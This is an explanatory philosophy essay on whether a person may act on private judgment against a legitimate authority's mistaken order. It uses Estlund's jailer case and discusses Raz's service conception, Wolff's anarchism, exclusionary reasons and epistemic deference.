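# Acting on One's Own Judgment Against a Legitimate Authority

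## Authority, legitimacy and private judgment

Moral and political philosophers have long asked what a person should do when a legitimate authority gives an order that the person believes is mistaken. The order may be a court's sentence, a tax law or a command to fight. Some philosophers think such an order can create a duty to obey even though it is wrong. Others think nobody ever has a duty to set their own judgment aside. Many views in between make the duty depend on how bad the mistake is, how it came about, and how sure of it the person can be.

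In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund describes a jailer, Jason, who has watched a man's trial on television. The court followed fair rules that protected the defendant. The jurors were people of normal ability who honestly tried to presume innocence, but they ignored evidence presented in court that cleared the man, and they convicted him. He was sentenced to twenty years. Jason could look the other way while the man escapes, and nobody would know he had done it on purpose. The man might be recaptured.

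In a second version, the man did embezzle $1,000, but he was sentenced to twenty years when anything over five would be indefensible. Jason could easily let him escape after five years. In Estlund's view, if Jason keeps holding him after that, he is knowingly jailing an innocent person.

The case is difficult because the court is legitimate, its order is wrong, and Jason, the jailer, can see that it is wrong. Changing any of these features removes most of the difficulty. Estlund finds it implausible that the jailer should obey if the government were simply rounding up its political opponents. If the jury had reached the right verdict, Jason would have no injustice to worry about. If he had missed the trial, he would have no evidence of his own to weigh against the verdict.

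Jason's view of the case is a private judgment in Estlund's deliberately minimal sense, meaning that it differs from the public verdict. Jason need not have any secret information, and in the first version he has none, since the evidence he relies on came out in open court.

Socrates faced a similar predicament after an Athenian jury condemned him to death in 399 BCE and his friends arranged his escape. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* recounts from Plato, he stayed and drank the hemlock, arguing that defying the judgment would break his agreements and mistreat his friends, his country and the laws of Athens. Jason's case differs because his obedience would harm someone else, whereas Socrates gave up his own life.

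### Authority and legitimacy

A directive is an instruction, order, law or verdict that an authority issues for people to follow. Its moral effects depend on whether its source has authority and legitimacy, two properties that everyday speech tends to merge. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands, and legitimacy as the moral permissibility of issuing and enforcing those commands because of the process that produced them. For example, a state that demands a tax lacks authority in that case if the demand creates no duty to pay, and it lacks legitimacy if jailing people who don't pay would be wrong.

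An institution can have legitimacy without authority, or authority without legitimacy. If Jason's court had only legitimacy, the state would do no wrong in keeping the man behind bars, even by posting extra guards, but its order would give Jason no duty to hold him. If the court had only authority, Jason would have a duty to hold the man, but the state would act wrongly if it enforced that duty. A "legitimate authority" in the full sense has both properties, and Jason's problem is hard because his court seems to have both.

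Theorists differ in how they use "legitimacy" and "authority". Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, complains that writers confuse political legitimacy with political authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) adds that many theorists outside political philosophy call a state a legitimate authority when its citizens largely accept its claims. Philosophers call this de facto authority, which depends on what people believe, and those beliefs may be mistaken.

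Authority also differs from power. Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, uses the example of a thief with a gun. The victim hands over his wallet because the alternative is worse, but he doesn't think the thief has a right to the money. Someone who accepts the government's authority does think it has a right to collect taxes. Wolff notes that people speak of cheating the government but never of cheating a thief.

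The nearest everyday model for authority is a promise. People give themselves new duties by promising, and an authority gives new duties to others by issuing a directive. Within limits, such a duty depends on who issued the directive and not on the merits of what it says, so philosophers call it content-independent. If the same jury had acquitted the man, Jason would have had a duty to let him walk out. Content-independence makes it possible for a wrong order to bind, and it also makes critics suspicious of the idea of authority.

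Some theorists hold a weaker view, on which people owe the state only a duty not to interfere with its enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a foreign power, which should keep out of a legitimate state's affairs but doesn't have to follow its laws. A neighbouring country should not free Jason's prisoner, but nobody expects it to guard him. Jason's own duty, if he has one, involves more than not interfering.

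### Believing a verdict and obeying it

Everything so far concerns practical authority, which is authority over what people do, whereas theoretical authority is authority over what they believe. A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe they have the illness. A patient who ignores it is probably being unreasonable, but is not disobeying an order.

Heidi Hurd's *Challenging Authority* (1991) compares advice, requests and commands. If someone who knows the weather advises you to take an umbrella, the advice is evidence that you already have a reason to take one, the rain, but it does not add another. When a friend asks for help, her asking is a new reason, which you weigh with the others. A mother who tells her son to take his umbrella "because I told you to" means her order to be sufficient by itself, and wants him to stop weighing it against his dislike of umbrellas. Hurd finds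 the same structure when drivers wait at a red light on an empty road at two in the morning, even though they can see that it would be safe to go.

Jason can obey the court without believing its verdict. He locks the cell every night because the court ordered it, though he still thinks the man is innocent. Belief doesn't guarantee obedience either, since a jailer who fully agreed with the jury might still take a bribe to leave a gate open.

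A jailer might hold a prisoner only because he has looked at the evidence and thinks the man guilty. This is easy to mistake for obedience, since he does what the court ordered. But in Wolff's sense he isn't obeying, because obeying means doing what someone says because they say it. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, draws much the same distinction between being moved by the obligation a command imposes and being moved by other merits of complying. The distinction hardly matters in daily life, because a state can be satisfied with conformity whatever the motive. It matters once the jailer changes his mind about the evidence, because if he was only agreeing with the court, he now has no reason to keep holding the prisoner.

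Knowing best and having the right to command are separate too. Patients defer to doctors because doctors know more, but as Estlund points out in *Democratic Authority*, a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. He asks anyone who infers a right to rule from expertise alone, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The question applies to Jason as much as to the court. Jason may understand the case better than the jurors did, but it takes a further argument to show that he should decide how long the man stays in prison.

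Hurd thinks that practical authority is incoherent, because it could never be rational to act against the balance of reasons as one sees it just because one is told to. On her view, any authority laws have is theoretical, meaning that they can only be evidence of what one should do. If a verdict is only evidence of what Jason should do, it stops binding him once he has better evidence. It can require him to hold a man he believes innocent only if it is more than evidence. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's answer to Hurd's worry is that a directive can be an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

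### What Jason ought to do

Even if the court's order gives Jason a duty, it doesn't follow that he should hold the man. A duty is pro tanto when it has real force but stronger considerations can outweigh it. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch creates a pro tanto duty, which is outweighed by the need to help a stranger who has a heart attack on the way to the restaurant. A person's all-things-considered duty is what they ought to do after weighing everything relevant. If the court has authority, Jason has a pro tanto duty to obey it, but that duty conflicts with his pro tanto duty not to imprison the innocent.

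When two duties conflict, philosophers disagree about what happens to the one that is outweighed. Massimo Renzo, writing about soldiers in unjust wars, holds that it keeps its original force, so a soldier who permissibly kills under orders still wrongs the person he kills. Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, finds this needlessly paradoxical. Following W. D. Ross, who introduced the term "prima facie duty", he prefers to say that the outweighed consideration was never a duty in that case, only a set of reasons that pointed towards one.

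This dispute is partly about words. Estlund's two logical points about soldiers, which also apply to jailers, matter more. First, the victim of an order can be wronged even if the person who carries it out does no wrong. Jason's prisoner certainly suffers a wrong, but the wrongdoer may be the state that ordered the imprisonment rather than the jailer. Second, and in favour of disobedience, a duty to obey may be outweighed in a particular case even if it is strong enough to require carrying out some wrongful orders. So neither the prisoner's innocence nor the court's authority is enough to settle the dispute.

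The word "ought" is also ambiguous. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes three senses that Derek Parfit distinguishes. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong assuming that what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe is true. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong assuming that the person's actual beliefs are true, whether or not they are well founded.

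In Estlund's version of the case, Jason *knows* that his prisoner is innocent, so the facts and his evidence agree. Suppose instead that the prisoner is guilty, although everything Jason has seen points the other way. Releasing him would be a mistake relative to the facts, but much easier to defend relative to Jason's evidence. A jailer who only believes his prisoner is innocent is therefore a harder case than one who knows it. His case is also more realistic, because outside a thought experiment nobody can stipulate that a jailer knows. A jailer who knows and a jailer who is confidently wrong may feel exactly alike, and jailers who try to follow the rule "release the innocent" will in practice release the people they believe to be innocent.

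Sánchez Brígido, in *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism*, objects that Estlund's and Renzo's conclusions are incompatible with the fact-relative view of morality that both assume. The worry may be that if what Jason ought to do depends on the facts, and the man is in fact innocent, then the fairness of the trial seems irrelevant. But a fair court also ordered Jason to hold him, and if authority is real, that is a morally relevant fact too. The fact-relative view settles the matter in favour of release only if the court's order gives Jason no moral reason to hold him.

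### Wolff's anarchist argument

Robert Paul Wolff argued that it does add nothing, and that no order from any state ever could. His argument, from his 1970 book *In Defense of Anarchism*, runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone who has free will and can reason has a continuing obligation to take responsibility for their actions.
2. Taking responsibility means working out for oneself what one ought to do, and making the final decision about it. Wolff, following Kant, calls this autonomy.
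3. To have authority is to have a right to other people's obedience, and to obey is to do what someone says because he says it.
4. A person who obeys in that sense lets another's will settle what he does, and so gives up his autonomy.
5. So nobody has a duty to obey a state, and no state has authority.

Wolff concludes that no state is legitimate, meaning that none has a right to obedience. In Estlund's terms, this is a claim about authority, and it leaves open whether a state may ever enforce its laws.

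Wolff also does not recommend general disobedience. On a sinking ship where everyone is following the captain's orders about the lifeboats, he would follow them too, because confusion would be harmful. He would do the same if a passenger had started giving orders and people had happened to listen. A jailer who shared Wolff's view might keep the cell locked because he had decided that prisons cannot work if jailers reconsider every verdict. But that would be his own decision on the merits, and he would be free to decide otherwise about this prisoner.

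The weak point in Wolff's argument is how much weight the first premise gives to the obligation to be autonomous. He admits that it is sometimes reasonable to forfeit autonomy, as when a patient commits himself to whatever treatment his doctor prescribes, and he even wonders whether it is ever reasonable not to in a world of technical expertise. If so, the obligation looks pro tanto, and Wolff needs to explain why it should always outweigh a duty to obey. The reasoning also threatens promises. Hurd, who recasts Wolff's conflict as one about rationality, accepts that it undermines both laws and promises or neither, and most people will be reluctant to give up promises.

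Consent raises a similar problem. *State-Tolerant Anarchism* endorses A. John Simmons's point that there is no reason to deny a state's legitimacy if everyone has agreed to comply with its laws. This defeats the claim that a legitimate state is impossible, but not the more modest claim that no existing state is legitimate, which Simmons himself defends. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* calls these two positions a priori and a posteriori anarchism. It says that Raz opposes the first but has some sympathy with the second, because he doubts that there is a general obligation to obey the law.

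The standard reply to Wolff disputes the fourth premise by arguing that deciding to obey can itself be an exercise of judgment. *A Few Words on Authority* observes that a rational person who accepts the law's authority may well reflect on whether to follow a particular rule, and that she shows the law full respect if she then decides not to break it. Estlund says something similar about jailers and soldiers. Whether to obey is a moral question an agent has to face, and sometimes the responsible answer is that one must carry out an order one disagrees with.

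Wolff can reply that if Jason reviews each order and complies when he judges that best, he is the passenger on the ship again, and the court's order has no special standing with him. The defender of authority then has to say that Jason judges the *source* of the orders. He asks whether this is the kind of court whose verdicts he should carry out even when they are mistaken, concludes that it is, and holds the man for that reason. In doing so, he seems both to obey and to act as a responsible agent, which is enough to show that Wolff's conflict is not inevitable.

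Showing that Jason has a duty is not enough. A gangster's driver can also reflect on his boss and decide to do whatever he says, and nobody thinks this gives the boss authority. The reply also doesn't say what Jason should do when his general judgment about the court conflicts with his particular judgment about this prisoner. The court's authority makes no difference to what he does if he may reopen the general question every time he disagrees, but if he may never reopen it, Wolff's complaint still applies.

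Jason therefore has three questions to answer. The first is whether what he saw on television gives him good grounds to think the jury was wrong, or whether the verdict of people who sat through the whole trial should make him doubt that. If he remains convinced that the man is innocent, he must then ask whether the order still binds him, which his confidence alone doesn't settle. If it doesn't bind him, he still has to ask what he may do. He could protest to the court, refuse to turn the key, resign, or leave a gate unlocked and say nothing, but being free to refuse wouldn't automatically make him free to arrange an escape.

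## Deference because the authority is more reliable

If Jason is going to trust the court instead of reconsidering its prisoners' cases himself, he needs a reason. An obvious one would be that the court is more likely to be right than he is. Joseph Raz built a theory of authority on this idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called it the service conception because he thought authorities earn their standing by helping people do what they already had reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a response to Wolff. If someone makes fewer mistakes by following another person's directives than by working everything out alone, following them seems responsible.

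Raz's example is an arbitrator. Two people who can't settle a dispute take it to a third person and agree to do what he decides. Suppose two neighbours, Anna and Ben, disagree about which of them should pay for a garden wall that has fallen down.

### Raz's account of authority

Under the *dependence thesis*, authorities should base their directives on reasons that apply to their subjects independently of the directives and that bear on what the subjects should do in the circumstances the directives cover. So the arbitrator should look at who built the wall, whose tree damaged it and what the neighbours agreed when it went up. Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that an authority may also respond to considerations such as the needs of a bureaucracy, provided that it acts primarily on its subjects' own reasons.

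The *normal justification thesis* is Raz's test for whether one person has authority over another. The normal way to pass it is to show that the subject would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to him, leaving aside the directives themselves, by accepting the directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Jason, for example, has a reason not to imprison innocent people. Jurors who hear all the testimony will usually judge guilt better than a jailer, so he will probably make fewer mistakes about whom to hold if he carries out their verdicts. Estlund raises a further question when he asks what makes the expert boss, namely whether being more reliable could give anyone a *right* to command.

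Under the *pre-emption thesis*, an authority's requiring an action is a reason to do it that replaces some of the subject's other reasons rather than being added to them all. Once the arbitrator has ruled that Anna should pay, she ought to pay because he ruled that way. She may no longer refuse on the ground that Ben's side of the wall was badly built, since the arbitrator was supposed to take that into account.

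In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz defends the account and modifies parts of it. He pairs the normal justification thesis with an *independence condition*, which requires that, on the matters in question, it be better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself without the authority's help. Choosing a husband might not meet this condition, since a woman might be right to choose for herself even if a good matchmaker would have found her a better one. Placani gives an example at the other extreme, in which a yacht club's board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by leaving the decision to the board.

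Placani objects that people may be unable to compare the value of getting something right with the value of deciding it themselves, in which case they can't tell whether the authority meets the condition. This is a problem for choices about how to live, but less of one for Jason, because the prisoner has far more at stake in whether Jason acts correctly than Jason has in making up his own mind. As Placani notes, Raz also accepts that passing both tests may not always be enough, since other moral considerations can affect whether an authority is legitimate.

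### Exclusionary reasons and counting twice

The pre-emption thesis relies on exclusionary reasons, which Raz had introduced in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). Moore notes in *Requiem for a Concept* that Raz later said the book's only novel thesis was that such reasons are widely used. Raz calls ordinary reasons for or against an action first-order reasons. Exclusionary reasons are second-order because they concern which first-order reasons to act on. A binding directive gives a first-order reason to do as directed and an exclusionary reason not to act on certain reasons for doing otherwise.

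Exclusionary reasons defeat the reasons they exclude, in Raz's words, "not by weight but by kind". An exclusionary reason defeats even very weighty considerations within its scope but has no effect on even trivial ones outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a manager who tells an employee to do a job in a certain way. The instruction may exclude the consideration that another way would be more efficient, but not the consideration that the job is dangerous or immoral. The law's claim is much broader than a manager's. According to Raz, the law claims to exclude every reason its subjects have for acting otherwise, except those the law itself allows.

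Raz argues that Anna shouldn't weigh the arbitrator's ruling along with her other reasons, because she would be counting the same reasons twice. Suppose the main reason for her to pay is the damage her tree did, and the arbitrator ruled against her because of it. If she weighs both the damage and the ruling, she counts the damage once directly and again through the ruling.

This argument shows that Anna shouldn't count the same reasons twice, but not that she should follow the ruling. The diner shouldn't add the total to the prices, but he can still add up the prices to check the total. Anna could likewise avoid double counting by ignoring the ruling and going back to the original reasons. Raz needs the normal justification thesis to explain why she shouldn't. If the arbitrator is better than she is at weighing these reasons, she will introduce more mistakes by correcting him than she removes.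 The argument for pre-emption therefore depends on how often each of them is right.

### One hundred choices

Suppose an authority and a subject each consider the same 100 choices between a right option and a wrong one. The authority picks the right option 90 times and the subject 70 times. Their errors are independent, so the subject is as reliable as usual in the cases the authority gets wrong.

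On these figures, both are right in 63 cases and both are wrong in 3. They agree in all of these, because there is only one wrong option to choose. In the remaining 34 cases they disagree. The authority is right in 27 of them and the subject in 7. The subject's score depends on what he does about the disagreements:

| What the subject does | Right choices out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always obeys | 90 |
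| Overrides at every disagreement | 70 |
| Overrides in 8 cases and is right in 5 | 92 |
| Overrides in 10 cases and is right in 4 | 88 |
| Overrides in exactly the 7 cases the authority got wrong | 97 |

Each override replaces the authority's answer with the subject's, so the subject gains a point when he is right and loses one when he is wrong. His score rises if he is right in more than half of the cases he selects. If he picked 10 of the 34 disagreements at random, he would be right in about 2, and his score would fall to about 84. Relaxing the assumption of independent errors would not help much. Even if the subject were right every time the authority was wrong, he would still be right in only 10 of what would then be 40 disagreements.

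So acting on his own judgment helps only if he can pick out the right cases. Believing that he is right doesn't distinguish them, because he believes that in all 34. His level of confidence would help if it tended to be higher in the 7 than in the 27, but many people are most confident about the things that make them angry.

*Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley 2023) discusses a compromise that Raz considered and rejected. The subject could allow for his own unreliability by treating the authority's reasons as, say, 20 percent stronger than they seem to him, and disobey only if he still disagrees. Raz argues that where this adjustment brings the subject round to the authority's view, he makes mistakes only as often as the authority does. Where he still disagrees, he is as unreliable as before, so he would do better to defer there too. The example of the 100 choices suggests that Raz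 could have made a stronger claim. The subject is wrong in 30 percent of cases overall, but in 27 of the 34 cases where he disagrees with the authority (79 percent).

Quigley replies that Raz assumes the subject has no other relevant information. The subject often does have some, and that may be why he still disagrees after making the adjustment. In the table, this information could explain the difference between a subject who overrides well in 8 cases and one who overrides badly in 10. Quigley is right that Raz's argument doesn't cover a subject with extra information. But the argument does put the burden on that subject to say what the information is and why it makes him more reliable than the authority.

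The table also counts all mistakes as equally bad, but the normal justification thesis is about reasons, and some reasons matter more than others. A subject who overrides 10 times and is right in 4 makes two more mistakes than he corrects. He still does better than he would by always obeying if each mistake he corrects is more than one and a half times as bad as each mistake he makes. A jailer who thinks that holding an innocent man is much worse than releasing a guilty one will therefore set himself a lower standard than being right more often than not, though he still has to know roughly how often he is right.

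### What private insight changes

Raz thinks that authority varies with the person and the subject, so the same law can bind one person and not another. His example is a pharmacologist who knows more about drugs than the officials who regulate them. The regulations may have no authority over her about which drugs are safe to take, though she should still defer to the law about other things.

The pharmacologist can do better without reviewing individual disagreements, as long as she knows that she is better than the authority at choices about drugs. Suppose that 20 of the 100 choices are about drugs, and that she gets 19 of these right while the authority gets 17. On the other 80, she gets 51 right and the authority gets 73. Her total is still 70 and the authority's is still 90. If she follows her own judgment about drugs and obeys on everything else, she gets 92 right.

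Raz makes a second exception in the arbitrator example, allowing the neighbours to ignore the decision if the arbitrator took a bribe, if he was drunk when he considered the case, or if important new evidence turns up. But they may not reweigh the reasons he was supposed to weigh. This matters to Jason because the evidence that clears his prisoner isn't new, and weighing it was the jury's job. If another man had confessed to Jason in a letter after the trial, Jason would have evidence that no jury had considered.

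Estlund stipulates that the jurors ignored the evidence, so one might answer that they failed to do their job, much like a drunk arbitrator. But real juries rarely explain their verdicts, and a jailer couldn't easily tell jurors who ignored a witness from jurors who listened to her and didn't believe her. If he concluded that they had ignored her, it would probably be because he found her convincing himself, and then his evidence that the jury failed would just be his own view of the case.

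For some orders, superior insight makes little difference. Someone who can prove that a country would have fewer accidents if everyone drove on the left should still keep to the right if that is the rule, because the rule has made that side safer. Raz counts this kind of coordination among the services that authorities provide. A verdict is different because a jury can't make a man guilty by convicting him. Quigley adds that coordination can't be sufficient for authority, because a tyranny can coordinate people too. On Raz's theory, an authority's directives must also be good guides to the reasons people have.

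### How finely to divide the domains

If the pharmacologist may act on her own judgment about drugs in general, she can presumably do so about the drugs for one disease, or about a single drug, if that is all she has studied. A patient without any training might know more than the regulator about how that drug affects his own body. Each step is reasonable, but the domain can keep shrinking until it contains only one decision, and then claiming to know better in that domain amounts to disagreeing with the order.

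The problem with going that far is that the subject can't tell which of the 100 choices the authority gets wrong. He would score 97 if he overrode the authority in exactly those cases. But if he overrides it whenever he thinks it is mistaken, he does so at every disagreement and scores 70.

In his 2006 article, Raz adds two requirements. The first, which Placani calls the knowability condition, is that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. The second, which Quigley quotes, is that an authority has no legitimacy over a domain if it can be known to fail the test in some part of it. So a subject can divide a domain only as finely as his knowledge of the authority's reliability allows.

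This suggests a practical test of whether a subject can say what sets his domain apart without mentioning his own answer to the disputed case. "Drug regulation" passes. So does "cases that depend on where the witness was that night", if the witness spent the night at the subject's house. In both, he has grounds for thinking he is better placed than the authority before he asks whether this particular order is right. "Cases in which the jury got it wrong" fails, because he has to decide the case to know whether it belongs in the domain.

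Jason does badly on this test. "Trials I watched on television" is an acceptable description, but it gives him no advantage, since the jurors sat through the same trial. "Trials in which the jury ignored decisive evidence" would give him an advantage, but he can usually identify those trials only by trusting his own assessment of the evidence. So on the service conception, a jailer in his position should normally hold the man. Raz accepts this kind of result. In a passage Quigley quotes, he says that even legitimate authorities make mistakes and that people should conform to their directives even when they are mistaken. He makes a separate exception for mistakes that people can clearly see without going through the reasons again.

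The test works less well for general laws. Legislators write for millions of people, and almost everyone knows something about their own circumstances that the legislators didn't. The description "cases in which I know a relevant fact that the lawmakers lacked" doesn't mention the subject's answer, but it could cover nearly any law he finds inconvenient. Quigley calls this kind of knowledge accidental expertise and thinks it is a serious problem for Raz.

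### Quigley's inconsistency argument

Quigley argues that Raz can't keep three parts of his theory together. These are that authority is piecemeal, that it excludes reasons, and that people can use it directly when they deliberate about what to do. The argument goes as follows:

1. Whether a directive binds someone depends on what she knows, and because of accidental expertise this can change from case to case. She can't list her exceptions in advance.
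2. An authority can't help her to act better unless she can know when she is under it.
3. To find out whether she is under it in a doubtful case, she has to consider how good her information is and whether the directive looks mistaken.
4. Exclusionary reasons are meant to keep exactly this kind of deliberation from deciding what she does.

So she has to deliberate in order to find out whether she may act on her deliberation.

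In Quigley's main example, a government responds to a pandemic by dividing the country into districts and restricting travel between them. Waivers are slow and hard to get, for good reasons. A woman has a sick relative who lives a few streets away, across a district boundary, and can't get proper care. She is no expert on pandemics, and she agrees that the government knows more about travel restrictions than she does. Quigley finds it obvious that she should cross the boundary. She can also see that the general rule is a poor guide to her case, because the government had to draw the line somewhere and didn't consider these two houses when it did.

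His second example concerns the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which advised early in the Covid-19 pandemic that most people didn't need masks. Quigley points out that people with no medical training could see that the CDC's reasoning was inconsistent, since it also wanted to save masks for medical staff. The example is weaker than the first as an argument about obedience, because the CDC was giving advice and nobody who wore a mask disobeyed it. But it does show that a non-expert can discover that an expert is unreliable on one question.

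Quigley concedes that some errors are too hidden for subjects to find and that others are too obvious to require deliberation. His objection concerns the orders in between, which he calls suspicious. He thinks subjects should respond to a suspicious order by considering everything they can, including the order's merits and the authority's record, which leaves nothing for an exclusionary reason to exclude. He would replace exclusion with habit. Most commuters take their usual route without thinking, but they reconsider when they hear about roadworks. In the same way, a citizen of a decent state could obey the law automatically until something unusual made her stop and think.

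Raz's best reply is to attack the third step. Asking whether an authority is reliable on a question is different from answering the question oneself. Someone who notices that the CDC has contradicted itself has learned something about the CDC without working out how well masks filter a virus. A neighbour who smells whisky on the arbitrator has a good reason to reject his ruling without reweighing the tree damage. A person can deliberate thoroughly about jurisdiction and still not consider the merits, and exclusionary reasons apply to the merits.

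This reply deals with the masks, but only partly with the travel restrictions. The government isn't unreliable about those, and the woman wants to cross because her relative needs her. Raz could say that the rule was never meant to reflect this need, so it doesn't exclude it. That is plausible if the government overlooked such cases. If it foresaw them and made waivers difficult to get anyway, the need is among the reasons it weighed, and she can act on it only by weighing it again. Raz must then either tell her to stay at home or admit that the exclusion no longer applies when the opposing reason is strong enough. The second option brings his view close to Quigley's, though it still excludes ordinary disagreements.

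### Hatzistavrou on what directives exclude

Exclusionary reasons also raise the question of whether Jason may even think about the evidence. Raz says he may think about it as much as he likes, so long as he doesn't act on his conclusions. Hatzistavrou, in *The deliberative and epistemic dimension of legitimate authoritative directives*, accepts the normal justification thesis but thinks Raz's answer permits too much. He argues that a legitimate directive also excludes weighing the reasons for and against it while being willing to follow one's own conclusion.

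Hatzistavrou compares reconsidering an authority's order to reconsidering one's own decision. Someone who has decided to spend the summer on Santorini, but weighs the pros and cons again every morning, ready to cancel, hasn't really decided, and her partner can't sensibly make plans to join her. Similarly, he thinks, when Leonidas ordered his 300 Spartans to hold Thermopylae, any soldier who felt free to weigh the order and follow his own conclusion would not have accepted Leonidas as his leader. Each soldier also needed to know that the others weren't weighing the order, or there would have been little point in getting into line. And if the commander's judgment is better than the soldier's, a soldier who reconsiders the order wastes effort and risks reaching the wrong conclusion.

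Hatzistavrou's ban still leaves people free to ask whether a rule applies to their situation, whether unusual circumstances defeat it, and how best to carry it out. A colonel ordered to train his regiment in the forest every Thursday may ask whether a forecast storm defeats the order. He may also go through the general's reasons as an idle exercise. By default, the subject should not reopen the question, but he may do so if he has a significant reason. Renzo's presumptive reasons similarly allow exclusion to lapse.

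One of Hatzistavrou's cases is very close to Jason's. A colonel has already concluded that his troops should retreat from a hill when the general orders him to hold it. He did nothing wrong by forming this view, and may even have had a duty to form one. But once the order arrives, he shouldn't weigh his view against it, ready to follow whichever seems better. Jason had also made up his mind before he had any order to carry out. On Hatzistavrou's account, if the court has authority over him, by default he shouldn't weigh his earlier judgment against the verdict when deciding what to do.

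Raz's defenders can reply that this goes further than the argument from reliability. In the example of the 100 choices, the score depends on what the subject does, so a jailer who rethinks every verdict with a completely open mind and then carries them all out still scores 90. Hatzistavrou himself says that the practical value of not reconsidering is indirect, because people who reopen a question are more likely to act on a wrong answer. This psychological claim will be truer of some people than of others. A jailer who never seriously asks whether a verdict was right is also less likely to notice that he has evidence the court never saw. Hatzistavrou can say that such evidence would be a significant reason to depart from the default, but Jason may have to reconsider the case before he realises that he has it.

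Quigley thinks Raz's own position is also unstable, because nobody can know in advance that thinking about something won't change what they do. He imagines an employee who saves himself trouble by never considering whether to leave work early. One day at lunch, the employee uses that afternoon as an example in a conversation about the policy and realises it would be an ideal time to go. If his policy is exclusionary, he has to stay at his desk only because thinking about leaving is usually too much effort, even though he has already done the thinking.

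That is a good objection when the only purpose of exclusion is to save effort, but the court's claim on Jason rests on its greater reliability. If he spends a week going over the trial and still thinks the man is innocent, he has used up the time that deferring would have saved, but the week hasn't made him a better judge of the evidence than the twelve jurors who heard all of it.

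## Private insight as evidence against an authority's verdict

Suppose Jason isn't a jailer. He watched the trial at home, read about the conviction the next day, and wants to know whether the man did it. Nobody has ordered him to do anything, so he only has to decide what to believe. He has his own view of the case, but he knows that twelve people who sat through the whole trial came to the opposite one.

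How much Jason's own view should count depends on where it comes from. He may have evidence the jurors didn't have, such as a letter in which another man confesses to the crime. He may have the same evidence but judge it differently, because he believed an alibi witness and they apparently didn't. Or he may disagree with the court about a moral question, as in Estlund's embezzlement case, where he accepts that the man is guilty but doesn't accept that the man deserves twenty years. Jason could feel equally sure in all three cases without being equally justified.

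### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Epistemic deference means letting someone else's verdict settle or heavily shape what one believes. Philosophers disagree about what a person who defers should do with their own reasons.

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, extends Raz's pre-emption thesis from action to belief. In her view, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason to believe it that replaces a person's other relevant reasons rather than adding to them. The jury is an authority for Jason if he conscientiously judges that he is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the jurors believe than by working it out himself. Lackey (2018) explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that the replaced reasons don't disappear. Jason would still remember the alibi witness, but he couldn't weigh her testimony against the verdict.

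Lackey defends what Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls a total evidence view, on which people should weigh an expert's word, often heavily, along with their other evidence. Her model is the expert witness, who only advises the jury. Jurors are not told that they must believe the pathologist. They hear experts from both sides and then make up their own minds.

McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, doubts that a belief could have authority. If he copies his neighbour's gardening techniques because she is good at gardening, he isn't obeying her, since she hasn't told him to do anything. People also don't hold beliefs in order to give others reasons, as they do when they issue orders. McMyler thinks telling someone something is true is closer to giving an order. A verdict, like telling or ordering, is a public act, so this objection applies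 less to it than to the jurors' private opinions.

The main argument for pre-emption is Raz's point about track records, which Zagzebski supports with experiments on guessing. Suppose a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red the rest. According to Lackey's summary, rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time, whereas people choose green only 75 percent of the time to try to match the frequencies. If their guesses are unrelated to the flashes, people are right 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Someone who sometimes follows his own opinion over a better judge's may lose accuracy in the same way.

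Lackey replies that people could do as well as the rats without replacing any reasons, by giving the better judge's opinion enough weight to outweigh them every time. So the experiments may support following the authority, but they don't support pre-emption over weighing. She adds that some policies would do better than always following the authority, such as following it except when one knows it is wrong.

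Her first point is sound, but the policy she recommends is hard to carry out because people usually can't tell which cases the authority gets wrong, as in the example of the 100 choices. Lackey also suggests making an exception when the authority's claim is highly doubtful, which is easier to do. This will help people with a reliable sense of what is doubtful and hurt the others.

### When an authority says something outrageous

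Lackey imagines a pastor telling a parishioner, who regards him as an authority on morality, that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces her other reasons, she should believe him, despite everything she knows about men and women. On the total evidence view, that knowledge easily outweighs his testimony.

Zagzebski had considered a similar case, in which a physician tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop treating the physician as an authority, because she trusts her own belief that she shouldn't take so many pills more than she trusts him. Lackey thinks this concedes too much. A person who grew up in a sexist community may hear the pastor's claim and still trust him. And the patient can see that the advice is absurd only because of what she already knows about pills, which she wasn't supposed to weigh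 against the physician's word.

Grundmann (2021), defending pre-emption in *Preemptive Authority*, agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails. He compares the patient to someone looking at widgets that appear red. If a trustworthy colleague says that a red lamp is shining on the widgets, their appearance no longer shows what colour they are, so looking again and seeing red wouldn't show that the colleague was wrong. For the same reason, Grundmann argues, a person can't reject an expert's judgment on the basis of reasons that the judgment has replaced.

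His own solution is to limit which of a layperson's reasons an expert's judgment replaces. They must belong to the expert's field, and the layperson must have no reason to think that the expert hasn't considered them. A patient in terrible pain can therefore reject a physician's conclusion from a brain scan that she feels none, because she has a way of knowing about her pain that the physician lacks. A layperson may also check whether other experts agree.

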